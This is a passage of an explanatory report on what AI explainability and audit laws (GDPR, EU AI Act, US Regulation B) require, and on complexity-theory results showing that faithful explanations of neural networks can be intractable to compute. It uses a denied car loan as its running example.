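# AI audit requirements when a faithful explanation of the model may be infeasible to compute

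## What explainability laws require and what an audit can check

Explainability requirements are legal duties to account for what an automated system did or how it works. They appear in data protection law, consumer credit law, and newer laws on artificial intelligence. They are easiest to satisfy when the system is a simple scorecard that adds up points. Many systems are now neural networks, which learn from examples and store what they learn in millions or billions of numbers called weights. Nobody writes down the rules a network follows, and a faithful explanation of how it reached a particular output may be infeasible to compute. Regulators and auditors therefore have to decide what they can still usefully demand.

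### One denied loan

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The lender's neural network takes forty entries from her application and credit file and estimates a 31% chance that she will default. The lender refuses anyone above 20%. She asks for an explanation, and the lender could answer in at least four ways.

The lender could describe the internal computation by listing which weights multiplied which entries and showing how the intermediate values combined into 31%. It could name the main factors, such as the applicant's card debt and two late payments. It could tell her what would have changed the result, for example that the estimate would have been 19% with $4,000 less card debt. Or it could describe how its staff built and checked the system, including which past loans they used, what the error rate was and who approved it.

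These answers could all be true, but they are useful to different people. The applicant can do something about her card debt. An engineer looking for a fault wants the computation. A bank supervisor may care most about how the lender tested the system, and a regulator worried about discrimination may skip explanations and compare refusal rates across thousands of applicants.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

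A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model produced its output. A plausible explanation sounds right to the person who receives it, whether or not it is faithful. If the lender's letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason, the applicant will probably believe it. If the network in fact counted her income in her favour, that reason is false, and she has no way of telling.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) argues that infinitely many explanations fit one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point, but only one explanation matches the process the system followed. Sheh and Monteath use the term "post-hoc rationalisation" for an explanation that an outside observer could have constructed. They think a rationalisation may be good enough when a service robot has to account for an odd detour, or even better than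 the truth if the user finds it easier to accept. For compliance and accident investigation, they want an explanation of the real process.

Faithfulness has parts that an auditor can test separately. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) distinguishes three: the explanation names only features that influenced the output, it names all of those features, and it covers the model's full rationale. The income letter names a feature that did not count against the applicant and omits the card debt, which did.

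A mechanistic explanation describes the internal computation that turns a network's input into its output. Researchers often look for circuits, which are parts of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour. An engineer can always give a trivially complete account by printing every weight and intermediate value. Sheh and Monteath reject this approach because, for all but the simplest problems, the printout is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. People want a short account that is still true. Proofs in complexity theory suggest that finding one can be computationally intractable, meaning that no known method stays practical as the problem grows, and that probably none exists.

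### Attributions and counterfactuals

Most explanation software avoids the internals. A feature attribution is a set of scores that divides a model's output among its inputs. In the common additive form, the output f(x) for an applicant x satisfies

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

where φ₀ is a baseline, such as the average estimate for all applicants, and each other φ is the share of one input. If the average applicant gets 12%, the lender has 19 percentage points to account for. The software might assign +9 to card debt, +7 to late payments, +5 to a short time at her address and −2 to income, with nothing left for the other entries.

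SHAP, a widely used method, computes such shares with a formula from game theory. It averages the change each input brings when the inputs are added one at a time, over every possible order. Forty inputs have about a trillion subsets, so for a general model the software usually approximates. Sovrano and colleagues warn that approximation can reduce faithfulness. The shares also depend on the comparison group. For example, card debt's share might fall below that of late payments if the comparison group were people the lender only just approved.

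Sovrano and colleagues give the attribution method exact SHAP five out of five, their top mark, both for naming only features that mattered and for missing none that did. These marks are their own judgements from the literature, and compare methods only with one another. Under Sheh and Monteath's definition, exact SHAP produces rationalisations because it probes the model from outside. The two assessments are largely compatible, because an attribution can be faithful to the network's inputs and outputs without showing what the network did in between. For example, "Card debt added nine points relative to the average applicant" can be exactly true without showing whether the network used card debt as a sign of financial strain or as a stand-in for something else, such as age.

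A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. The software searches for the input x′ closest to x that the lender would have approved. Somebody has to define "close", for example by deciding whether $4,000 of debt is a bigger change than two more years at the same address. The search can also return different answers on different runs. For this reason, Sovrano and colleagues give DiCE, a common counterfactual tool, one out of five for stability, although they rate its individual answers as accurate.

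Each of these methods can explain one decision, which is a different task from explaining a model's whole behaviour. Card debt may have decided this application but matter little for most others. An average over all applicants can hide a group that the network treats quite differently. As Sheh and Monteath point out, a rationalisation may also hold only near the cases someone has examined, and in general the only way to find where it fails is to keep probing.

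### What the legal texts ask for

The table gives the main duties, with the words on which most of the argument turns.

| Source of the duty | What it requires | Who receives it | Does it reach inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | The person concerned | Partly, through "logic" |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance "to contest the decision" | The person concerned | No |
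| US credit denial notices (Regulation B) | "specific" reasons that indicate the "principal reason(s)" | The applicant | No, only the factors |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Enough transparency "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | The organisation using the system | Indirectly |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken" | The affected person | No |
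| Bank model risk guidance | Validation and challenge by people independent of the developers | The bank and its supervisors | Yes, as design and method |
| Frontier developer laws, such as California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | The public and the state | No |

The American duty is the most concrete. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's text of the rule with official commentary, rules out vague answers, such as telling an applicant only that she missed the qualifying score. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which in effect requires a faithful explanation. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is acceptable even though "too short a period of residence"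 would tell her more. Sheh and Monteath likewise distinguish identifying the attributes a system used from showing how it used them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to addressing the model's internal workings when it refers to "the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, it generally gives the person a right to human intervention and to contest the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) connected the two provisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" and held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough.

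Under *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations". This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, but only where no other EU law already provides it. *Article 13* covers what the provider, the company that develops the system, must tell the deployer. "Where applicable", this includes the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining an output. A provider whose system has no such ability might argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have a general duty to make outputs interpretable.

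Of these provisions, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the most detail about a system's internals, in technical documentation that the applicant will probably never see. For a high-risk system, it must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", what the designers set the system to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The last phrase appears in a list of design specifications, next to the main design choices and their rationale, so it seems more natural to read it as requiring a description of the settings and inputs that the designers chose, though engineers could read it as a demand to explain individual weights.

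Some of these requirements are not yet in force. Under amendments made in 2026, the requirements for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, so it is uncertain how far anyone can rely on Article 86 before the end of 2027.

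None of these texts requires a mechanistic explanation, but the difficulty of producing one still matters. Regulation B and the GDPR, as the court reads it, both require an account that is short and true, and somebody has to establish that it is true. A lender who certifies that card debt was a principal reason is making a claim about how the network used forty inputs. If the network is large and the inputs interact, even the lender's own engineers may find that claim hard to verify.

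### What an audit adds

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards fixed in advance. It distinguishes auditability from explainability, since an auditor can evaluate a system's compliance whether or not the system is explainable. It also lists opacity among the main technical obstacles to auditing AI. Both claims can be right, because how much an auditor needs to know about the model depends on the standard. An auditor can check whether a lender tested its model before release without knowing anything about the weights, but needs some knowledge of what the model did to check whether the reasons in a denial letter were the real ones.

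The standard also has to be definite enough for a system to fail it, and "clear and meaningful" is not, at least on its own. Verma and colleagues observe that the AI Act offers no specific technique or enforcement mechanism for explainability in audits. Sovrano and colleagues try to fill the gap by translating the Act's provisions into measurable properties. They read Article 86 as requiring a faithful, stable and brief explanation of one decision after the fact, and Annex IV as requiring a detailed account of the whole model before use. Their reading is sensible, but the word "faithful" appears in neither provision.

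Auditor access also limits what an audit can check. It may cover only queries, or also the weights, training data, internal documents and staff. An auditor who can only send queries can rerun the loan application with $4,000 less debt and see whether the answer changes, but cannot learn whether the lender ignored a warning from its own testers. Internal auditors usually have better access but less credibility. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results.

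### Three regimes and five questions

Three kinds of requirement would let a regulator hold a company to account without a full description of the network's internals.

A counterfactual regime requires the company to tell people what would have changed their result. In the loan case, the lender tells the applicant about the $4,000 and has to stand by it. An outcome-based regime relies on outcome tests, which check what a system does across many cases, not how it does it. A regulator might compare refusal rates between groups of similar applicants, or compare predicted defaults with actual ones. A process-based regime imposes process duties, which require the company to follow a set of steps in building and running the system, record them and submit them for review. Bank model risk guidance and the frontier developer laws are mostly process-based, as is much of Annex IV, which requires signed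 and dated test reports.

Five questions help to compare them, and the answers often pull in different directions.

- Can a company meet the requirement? A duty to hand over a complete and readable mechanistic explanation of a large network probably fails here. A duty to keep test logs does not.
- Can an auditor check it? The $4,000 claim takes one query, provided that the lender has kept the version of the model that made the decision. A claim that the network "relied on" card debt is much harder to settle.
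- Can the company game it? Many true counterfactuals usually exist for one refusal, and a lender can choose the least embarrassing. It can likewise choose the comparison group that gives the most flattering attribution, or produce excellent paperwork for a bad model.
- Does it help the affected person? Refusal rates tell the woman nothing about her own application. She may still gain more from a regulator who acts on them than from a letter about her card debt.
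- Does it work for a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time?

Older explainability laws are hardest to apply to general-purpose models. Credit rules are written for decisions about a named person based on a list of factors. If a lender gives a frontier model the whole application as text, an explanation can no longer divide the result among a fixed list of entries, and rewording a sentence might change the result as much as paying off a debt. The same model may also write software or answer medical questions for millions of other users. The harms that concern regulators in those uses may not involve a decision about an individual, so there may be no applicant with a right to ask for reasons.

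## What has been proved about the difficulty of explaining neural networks

A lender can state the true reasons for refusing a loan only if someone can find them. Since 2020, researchers have proved how much computation this takes for several kinds of explanation and model. They use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them grows as the problems get bigger.

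### Five classes of problem

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input quadruples the work for a method that takes n² steps, but adding a single item doubles the work for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, which soon becomes impractical on any computer as the input grows.

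NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check once completed. Everything in P is also in NP. Whether NP contains anything more is the P versus NP question, which was still open at the end of November 2026. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. An NP-hard problem is at least that hard, whether or not it is in NP.

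coNP is the mirror image of NP: every "no" has a proof that is quick to check. One solution is enough to disprove the claim that a Sudoku has no solution, but nobody knows a way of proving such claims that is always short.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, combines the two. A typical problem in it is to decide whether some choice works whatever happens next, as when a chess player looks for a move that holds up against every reply. #P, pronounced "sharp P", is the class of counting problems, such as how many solutions a puzzle has. Complexity theorists widely believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems than NP, and that #P is harder still.

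### Four questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turned everyday kinds of explanation into problems that fit these classes. Their models take n yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. For a model M and an input x, they consider four questions:

- Minimum change required: is there an input y that differs from x in at most k places and gets the other output, so that M(y) ≠ M(x)?
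- Minimum sufficient reason: are there k or fewer inputs whose values settle the output, whatever values the remaining inputs take?
- Checking a sufficient reason: does this particular set of inputs settle the output?
- Counting completions: if some inputs keep their values and the others vary freely, how many of the resulting combinations get a "yes"?

The minimum change is a counterfactual explanation. A sufficient reason is close to what people usually mean by "because". The count gives the probability of a "yes" if all combinations are equally likely.

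Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of model. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cutoff, much like a scorecard. A decision diagram is a flow chart in which no path contains the same question twice; decision trees are the most familiar kind. A multilayer network computes weighted sums in several layers and replaces negative values with zero between layers.

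| Question | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

Three of the questions are easy for a linear classifier because each input raises or lowers the sum by a fixed amount. A program can sort the inputs by the size of their effect and test the top k. Sorting doesn't work for a network because the effect of one input depends on the others. Networks can also compute any logical formula, since max(0, 1 − x) acts as NOT and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) acts as AND. A fast method for explaining every network would therefore solve logic problems for which nobody has found a fast method in decades.

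Some problems in the table are hard even for simple models. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for a decision tree, and exact counting is #P-complete for a linear classifier. The count can be approximated quickly for a linear classifier, but Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, it cannot be for a neural network.

### A network with three inputs

Suppose a lender's network has only three inputs: whether the applicant has a credit card (x₁), whether she has ever paid late (x₂), and whether she moved house in the past year (x₃). It has two hidden units and one rule for the output:

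h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₃ − x₁)

refuse if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1

| Card | Paid late | Moved | h₁ | h₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |

The outcome depends on late payments for people with a card and on a recent move for everyone else. No scorecard could reproduce this rule. The lender refuses applicants 110 and 001 and approves 101 and 010. Each pair contains one card, one late payment and one move, so a scorecard would give both pairs the same total. But the refused applicants would each have to reach the cutoff and the approved applicants would each have to stay below it, so the refused pair would need a higher total.

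Now take an applicant with a card, a late payment and a recent move (111), whom the lender refuses. To find her smallest sufficient reason, start with single inputs. The card alone is not sufficient, because the lender approves 100. The late payment alone is not sufficient because it approves 010, and the move alone is not sufficient because it approves 101. Among the pairs, card and move are not sufficient, again because of 101. Card and late payment are sufficient, since the lender refuses both 110 and 111. Late payment and move are also sufficient, since it refuses both 011 and 111.

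She therefore has two smallest sufficient reasons. Both correctly describe how the network behaves, but only one matches its computation. h₁ equals 1 because of the card and the late payment, while h₂ equals 0, so the move contributed nothing. A letter that gave the late payment and the move as the reasons would misdescribe the computation, yet it would pass every test an auditor could run from outside the network.

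With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible applicants. A computer that tries a million of them per second would need about 13 days for forty inputs and about 36,500 years for sixty. Inputs that can take many values, such as income, increase the number further.

Some questions can be answered from a small part of the table. There are 10,700 ways to change at most three of forty inputs, so the computer can find any counterfactual of that size almost instantly. Confirming by brute force that three given inputs are a sufficient reason means running the network on all 2³⁷ combinations of the other inputs, about 137 billion, which takes 38 hours. There are also 9,880 possible sets of three, though most of the wrong ones would fail after a few trials. Some methods are faster than brute force, but unless P = NP, none of them runs in polynomial time on every network.

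### Hard to find, easy to check

These two searches differ because of the form of the claim. "This change would have led to approval" is a claim that something exists, so the lender can give the change to an auditor, who checks it by running the model once on the changed application. The check is the same whether the lender found the change by luck or after a month of computing.

"These three facts settled the outcome" is a claim about every possible combination of the other facts. One exception refutes it, so a false claim can be easy to expose, but confirming a true one may require checking every combination. Likewise, an auditor has to repeat the search to confirm that a $4,000 reduction in card debt was the smallest change that would have been enough.

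Random sampling can partly check a claimed reason. If at least 1% of the possible combinations of input values contradict the reason, testing 299 random combinations has at least a 95% chance of finding one that does. The test can miss much rarer exceptions, and many random combinations describe people who could not exist. It is probably good enough for a denial letter, but it is much weaker evidence for a safety claim about a model with millions of users, because someone may deliberately look for the exceptions.

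### The search for circuits

The results above concern inputs and outputs. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies the same kind of analysis to the search for mechanistic explanations. It defines a circuit as a set of neurons in a multilayer network. A circuit is sufficient if it still gives the network's output when all other neurons are switched off. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the useful question is whether there is a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons.

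Deciding whether a network contains a small circuit that reproduces its output on a single input is NP-complete, though a proposed circuit can be checked by running it once. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and there is no known quick way to check a proposed circuit either. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why researchers sometimes find circuits that look faithful on their test data but fail on other inputs.

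Other questions about circuits are also hard. Finding a small set of neurons that can change the output for a single input is NP-complete, whether an engineer removes the neurons, holds them at a fixed value, or patches them by copying in their values from a run on another input. Finding a necessary circuit, which overlaps with every sufficient circuit, is NP-hard and may be harder than NP-complete problems. Counting the sufficient circuits is #P-complete.

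Adolfi and colleagues show that even finding a sufficient circuit close to the smallest possible size is hard. They rule out fast methods that guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of its size. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic method: one that errs on only a few problems, one that is right with high probability, and one that is always right and usually fast. Like the other results, these depend on standard but unproved assumptions.

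The problem stays hard even when the network is shallow, its weights are small and the circuit itself is small. Depth still has some effect. Under a further assumption, and for networks whose weights have few digits, Barceló and colleagues show that the minimum change is strictly harder to find with 36 layers than with six. But all their hardness results for networks already hold with a small, fixed number of layers.

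Adolfi and colleagues also found questions that are easy to answer. A program can quickly list the neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another. If a chosen group of neurons is small, a program can also quickly test whether a behaviour survives the loss of any few of them. The most useful of these relaxed questions is probably the search for a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient to produce the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would make it insufficient.

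A program can find a circuit that produces the behaviour and includes at least one neuron the circuit needs to produce it. The program puts the neurons in some order and switches them off from one end. The behaviour is intact with none switched off and gone with all of them off, so at some point switching off one more neuron must break it. By halving the range each time, the program can find such a neuron in about twenty tests for a network of a million neurons. However, the rest of the circuit may consist largely of neurons that do nothing for the behaviour.

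Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular discovery software is, in effect, good at this easier problem. One well-known algorithm tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal does little harm. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. If they are right, an auditor who receives a circuit from such software can trust that some part of it is important, but should not assume that every part is.

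### A limit on length

Unlimited computing power would still not guarantee a usable explanation, because a faithful one might be too long to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a lower bound on its length. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can calculate from it, to any precision, how likely the model is to give each possible output. Their inequality is

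E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

Here X is an input, Y is the correct output and E is an average over the model's environment. Q(Y|X) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct output. Its negative logarithm, the log perplexity, is small when the model performs well. The explanation e has |e| characters of at most L bits each. C(Y|X), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. The constant c is the same for every model.

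If a model performs well in a complex environment, its explanation has to be long. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to encode the correct output in about −log Q(Y|X) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the output, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. In a complex environment that shortest program is long, and because good performance keeps the code short, the explanation has to make up the difference.

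Suppose the shortest program for a typical answer takes 10,000 bits and the model's log perplexity is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs just under 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters of plain text, which is less than a page. For one prompt, the bound cannot greatly exceed the length of the answer, because a program can always produce an answer by storing and printing it.

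The bound sets no useful limit on the length of an explanation for a single refused loan. The output is one word, and "this applicant gets a refusal" is completely faithful under the definition, although it explains nothing. The bound is useful for a model's whole behaviour. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model has to be at least about as long as the explanation for any one input. The required length grows if one treats a million prompts as a single long input, since there may be no short program that produces all the answers. The file of weights, together with the code that runs it, already meets their definition of a completely faithful explanation. The theorem rules out a drastically shorter one if the environment is as complex as they suppose. Nobody can calculate that complexity for a real environment, and they describe this part of their argument as a hypothesis.

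The theorem places no limit on computing time, so a short explanation might exist but take centuries to find. It also covers only complete faithfulness, and Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to future work. They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete, and that developers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Assuming incompleteness seems a sensible working assumption for large models. It does not excuse a lender who gives a false reason for a decision, because a short, true statement about one decision can exist even if no short description of the whole model does.

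### How far the hardness results reach

The hardness results depend on P ≠ NP or related assumptions, and those about small parameters need a stronger assumption. Mathematicians may settle part of this soon. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) explains the result using the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Computing the permanent is #P-complete even when the table contains only zeros and ones. The new theorem implies that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute it in a polynomial number of steps. A method that works on individual bits might still succeed, so P versus NP remains open.

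According to Basu and Sabin, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt near. Such a proof would make many results about explanations unconditional. A proof of P = NP would remove the barrier in principle but might not provide a method fast enough to use.

A bigger problem with applying these results to policy is that they describe the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves it for every network, but a particular lender's network may still be easy to explain. Programs that solve logic puzzles routinely handle large instances of NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit searches into such puzzles. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work.

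Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far points the other way, because existing methods often disagree with one another or return unfaithful circuits. These failures are some evidence that the problem is hard, but poor methods would fail in the same ways on an easy problem. A regulator who wants to know whether an explanation is feasible for a given system probably learns more by asking the developer to produce one than by reading the theorems.

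Researchers can already produce circuits with guarantees for small networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) feed the same image to a network and its circuit. A verifier, software that proves statements about all inputs in a region, then has to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount, however the pixels vary within a small range. They compared these certified circuits with ordinary ones tested only on sample images.

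| Image set | Ordinary circuits that held up across the range | Time per ordinary circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 180 seconds |

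All of the certified circuits still matched the network after tiny changes to the image, and they were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. It may matter more to an auditor that most of the ordinary circuits matched the network on the samples but stopped matching it after such changes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so interpretability work on frontier models has to rely on weaker evidence.

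*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches larger networks, including the small language model GPT-2 Small, by certifying a different property, the circuit's stability. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and changing a few photographs can lead to a different circuit. Anani and colleagues run the discovery software on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that nearly always appear. They can then guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the circuit would stay the same if somebody added, removed or replaced a few examples. Their circuits were also more accurate than ordinary ones on unfamiliar images. However, a circuit with this guarantee can still misdescribe the network.

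### Models built to be simple

Requiring lenders to use simpler models would not reliably make those models easier to explain. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. A single linear classifier is easy to explain by most measures, but an ensemble of only two is intractable for every type of explanation they considered. For ensembles of decision trees, several types of explanation stay tractable as long as the number of trees is small, but shrinking the trees while keeping many of them does not help.

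Additive models give each input its own function and add up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + β₂f₂(x₂) + … + βₖfₖ(xₖ)

Many people regard additive models as interpretable by design, since one can plot each function separately. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that this depends on the types of inputs and functions, which a regulator might not think to ask about. If each input takes one of a few fixed values, smallest sufficient reasons and minimum changes can be found in polynomial time. If the inputs are continuous and the functions are small neural networks or sets of boosted trees, finding the minimum change is NP-complete. If the functions are smooth curves instead, finding it is easy again.

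They also found that exact SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, can be easy to compute for a score but hard to compute for the decision based on it. For an additive model with a few fixed values per input, a program can quickly compute them for the numerical score, but computing them for the yes-or-no decision is #P-complete. A lender with such a model could therefore explain exactly why an applicant's score was high, yet have no fast general method for calculating exactly how much each input contributed to the refusal. Rounding the model's coefficients can make the calculation practical.

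Designers can exploit this kind of structure. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) developed a method for additive models whose functions are small neural networks. It first measures, for all inputs in parallel, how far each function could push the output towards the opposite decision. It then sorts the inputs by that distance and finds a smallest sufficient reason. The number of verifier runs this takes grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. They describe the same task as infeasible for general networks, even on toy examples. A lender with forty entries on a form could adopt such a design, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. The design would be hard to apply to a language model, because what one word contributes to an answer depends on the words around it.

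## Stating the reasons for a credit denial

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to tell the applicant the main reasons, however complicated its model is. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The reasons have to be true to serve the duty's two purposes, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Lenders that have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct errors in their files or improve their chances next time.

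### What the notice must contain

Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to send its decision. The duty to give reasons for a denial also applies when a lender worsens the terms of an existing account or refuses to raise a credit limit. The reasons must be specific and accurate, but the lender need not explain how a factor affected the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the official commentary on the rule. Its *Comment for 1002.9* doesn't set a number of reasons that a lender must give, but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender has to disclose a principal reason for a denial even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear, as it may be with the age of the applicant's car. If an application passes the scoring model but an employee then turns it down, the reasons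 have to come from the employee's review.

Lenders may choose how to identify the principal reasons for a denial. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These methods can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 25 for card use. Applicants who only just passed average 30 and 40, so she falls further below their average on card use. All applicants average 45 on both, so she falls further below that average on credit history. The lender could defend either as the main reason, even though the scorecard is simple enough to work through by hand.

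The CFPB used to give separate guidance on machine learning. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, it told lenders to "validate the accuracy" of their method for finding reasons, as Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, but did not specify how. A 2023 circular covered the use of sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give reasons for a denial, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues note that a 2026 rule removing the effects test from Regulation B left the notice requirements in place. The commentary makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

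### Calculating the reasons

A scorecard shows the points for each factor directly. With a neural network, the lender needs some way of dividing the result among the factors. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure they developed at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. They use Baseline Shapley, a relative of SHAP that compares the refused applicant with a single reference applicant. It has five steps:

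1. Group related inputs into factors that a letter can name. For example, three measures of late payment become one factor.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the lender would approve.
3. Start with the reference applicant's values and switch the factors, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. Record how much each switch changes the model's output.
4. Do this for every possible order of switching, and average the changes for each factor.
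5. Report the factors with the largest averages.

The contribution of factor k is

Eₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S ∪ {k}) − f(S) ]

Here f(S) is the output for an invented applicant who has the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. K is the number of factors, |S| is the number in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out k. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before k. The contributions add up to the difference between the two applicants' outputs. Nair and colleagues measure the output in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of default, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale.

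The calculation takes 2ᴷ runs of the model for K factors, which is 1,024 runs for ten factors and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider twenty factors practical. The car loan application has forty entries, so the lender would have to group them first to make an exact calculation practical. This is compatible with the hardness results because comparing two applicants on a short list of factors is a much smaller problem than determining whether certain facts would settle the outcome for every possible applicant.

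Grouping also affects which reasons appear. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated records of 50,000 card customers, with a cutoff at a 25% estimated probability of default. One refused applicant had an estimated probability of 85.8%. Three overlapping measures of late payment accounted for 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% of the difference from the reference applicant, and her short credit history accounted for 26.5%. A letter giving the top two reasons would have mentioned late payment twice and omitted her credit history. After grouping, late payment accounted for 75.7% and credit history for 30.2%, with a small negative share for her debts, so a two-reason letter would name both late payment and credit history.

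However, a group can be too broad to be useful. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group of inputs about revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large contribution from this group does not show whether the applicant had a high balance, a low limit or a high ratio of balance to limit. A lender also generally cannot get a group's contribution by running standard software on the separate inputs and adding up the results.

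The choice of reference applicant also matters. The contributions add up exactly whichever applicant the lender picks, so correct arithmetic does not show that the comparison was sensible. In Nair and colleagues' example, the reference applicant had a default probability of only 1.6%, far below the cutoff. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using an applicant close to the cutoff, since the notice should explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving her. Their argument is persuasive, but the CFPB also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, so it would be hard to call other choices unlawful.

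### An important factor that drops out

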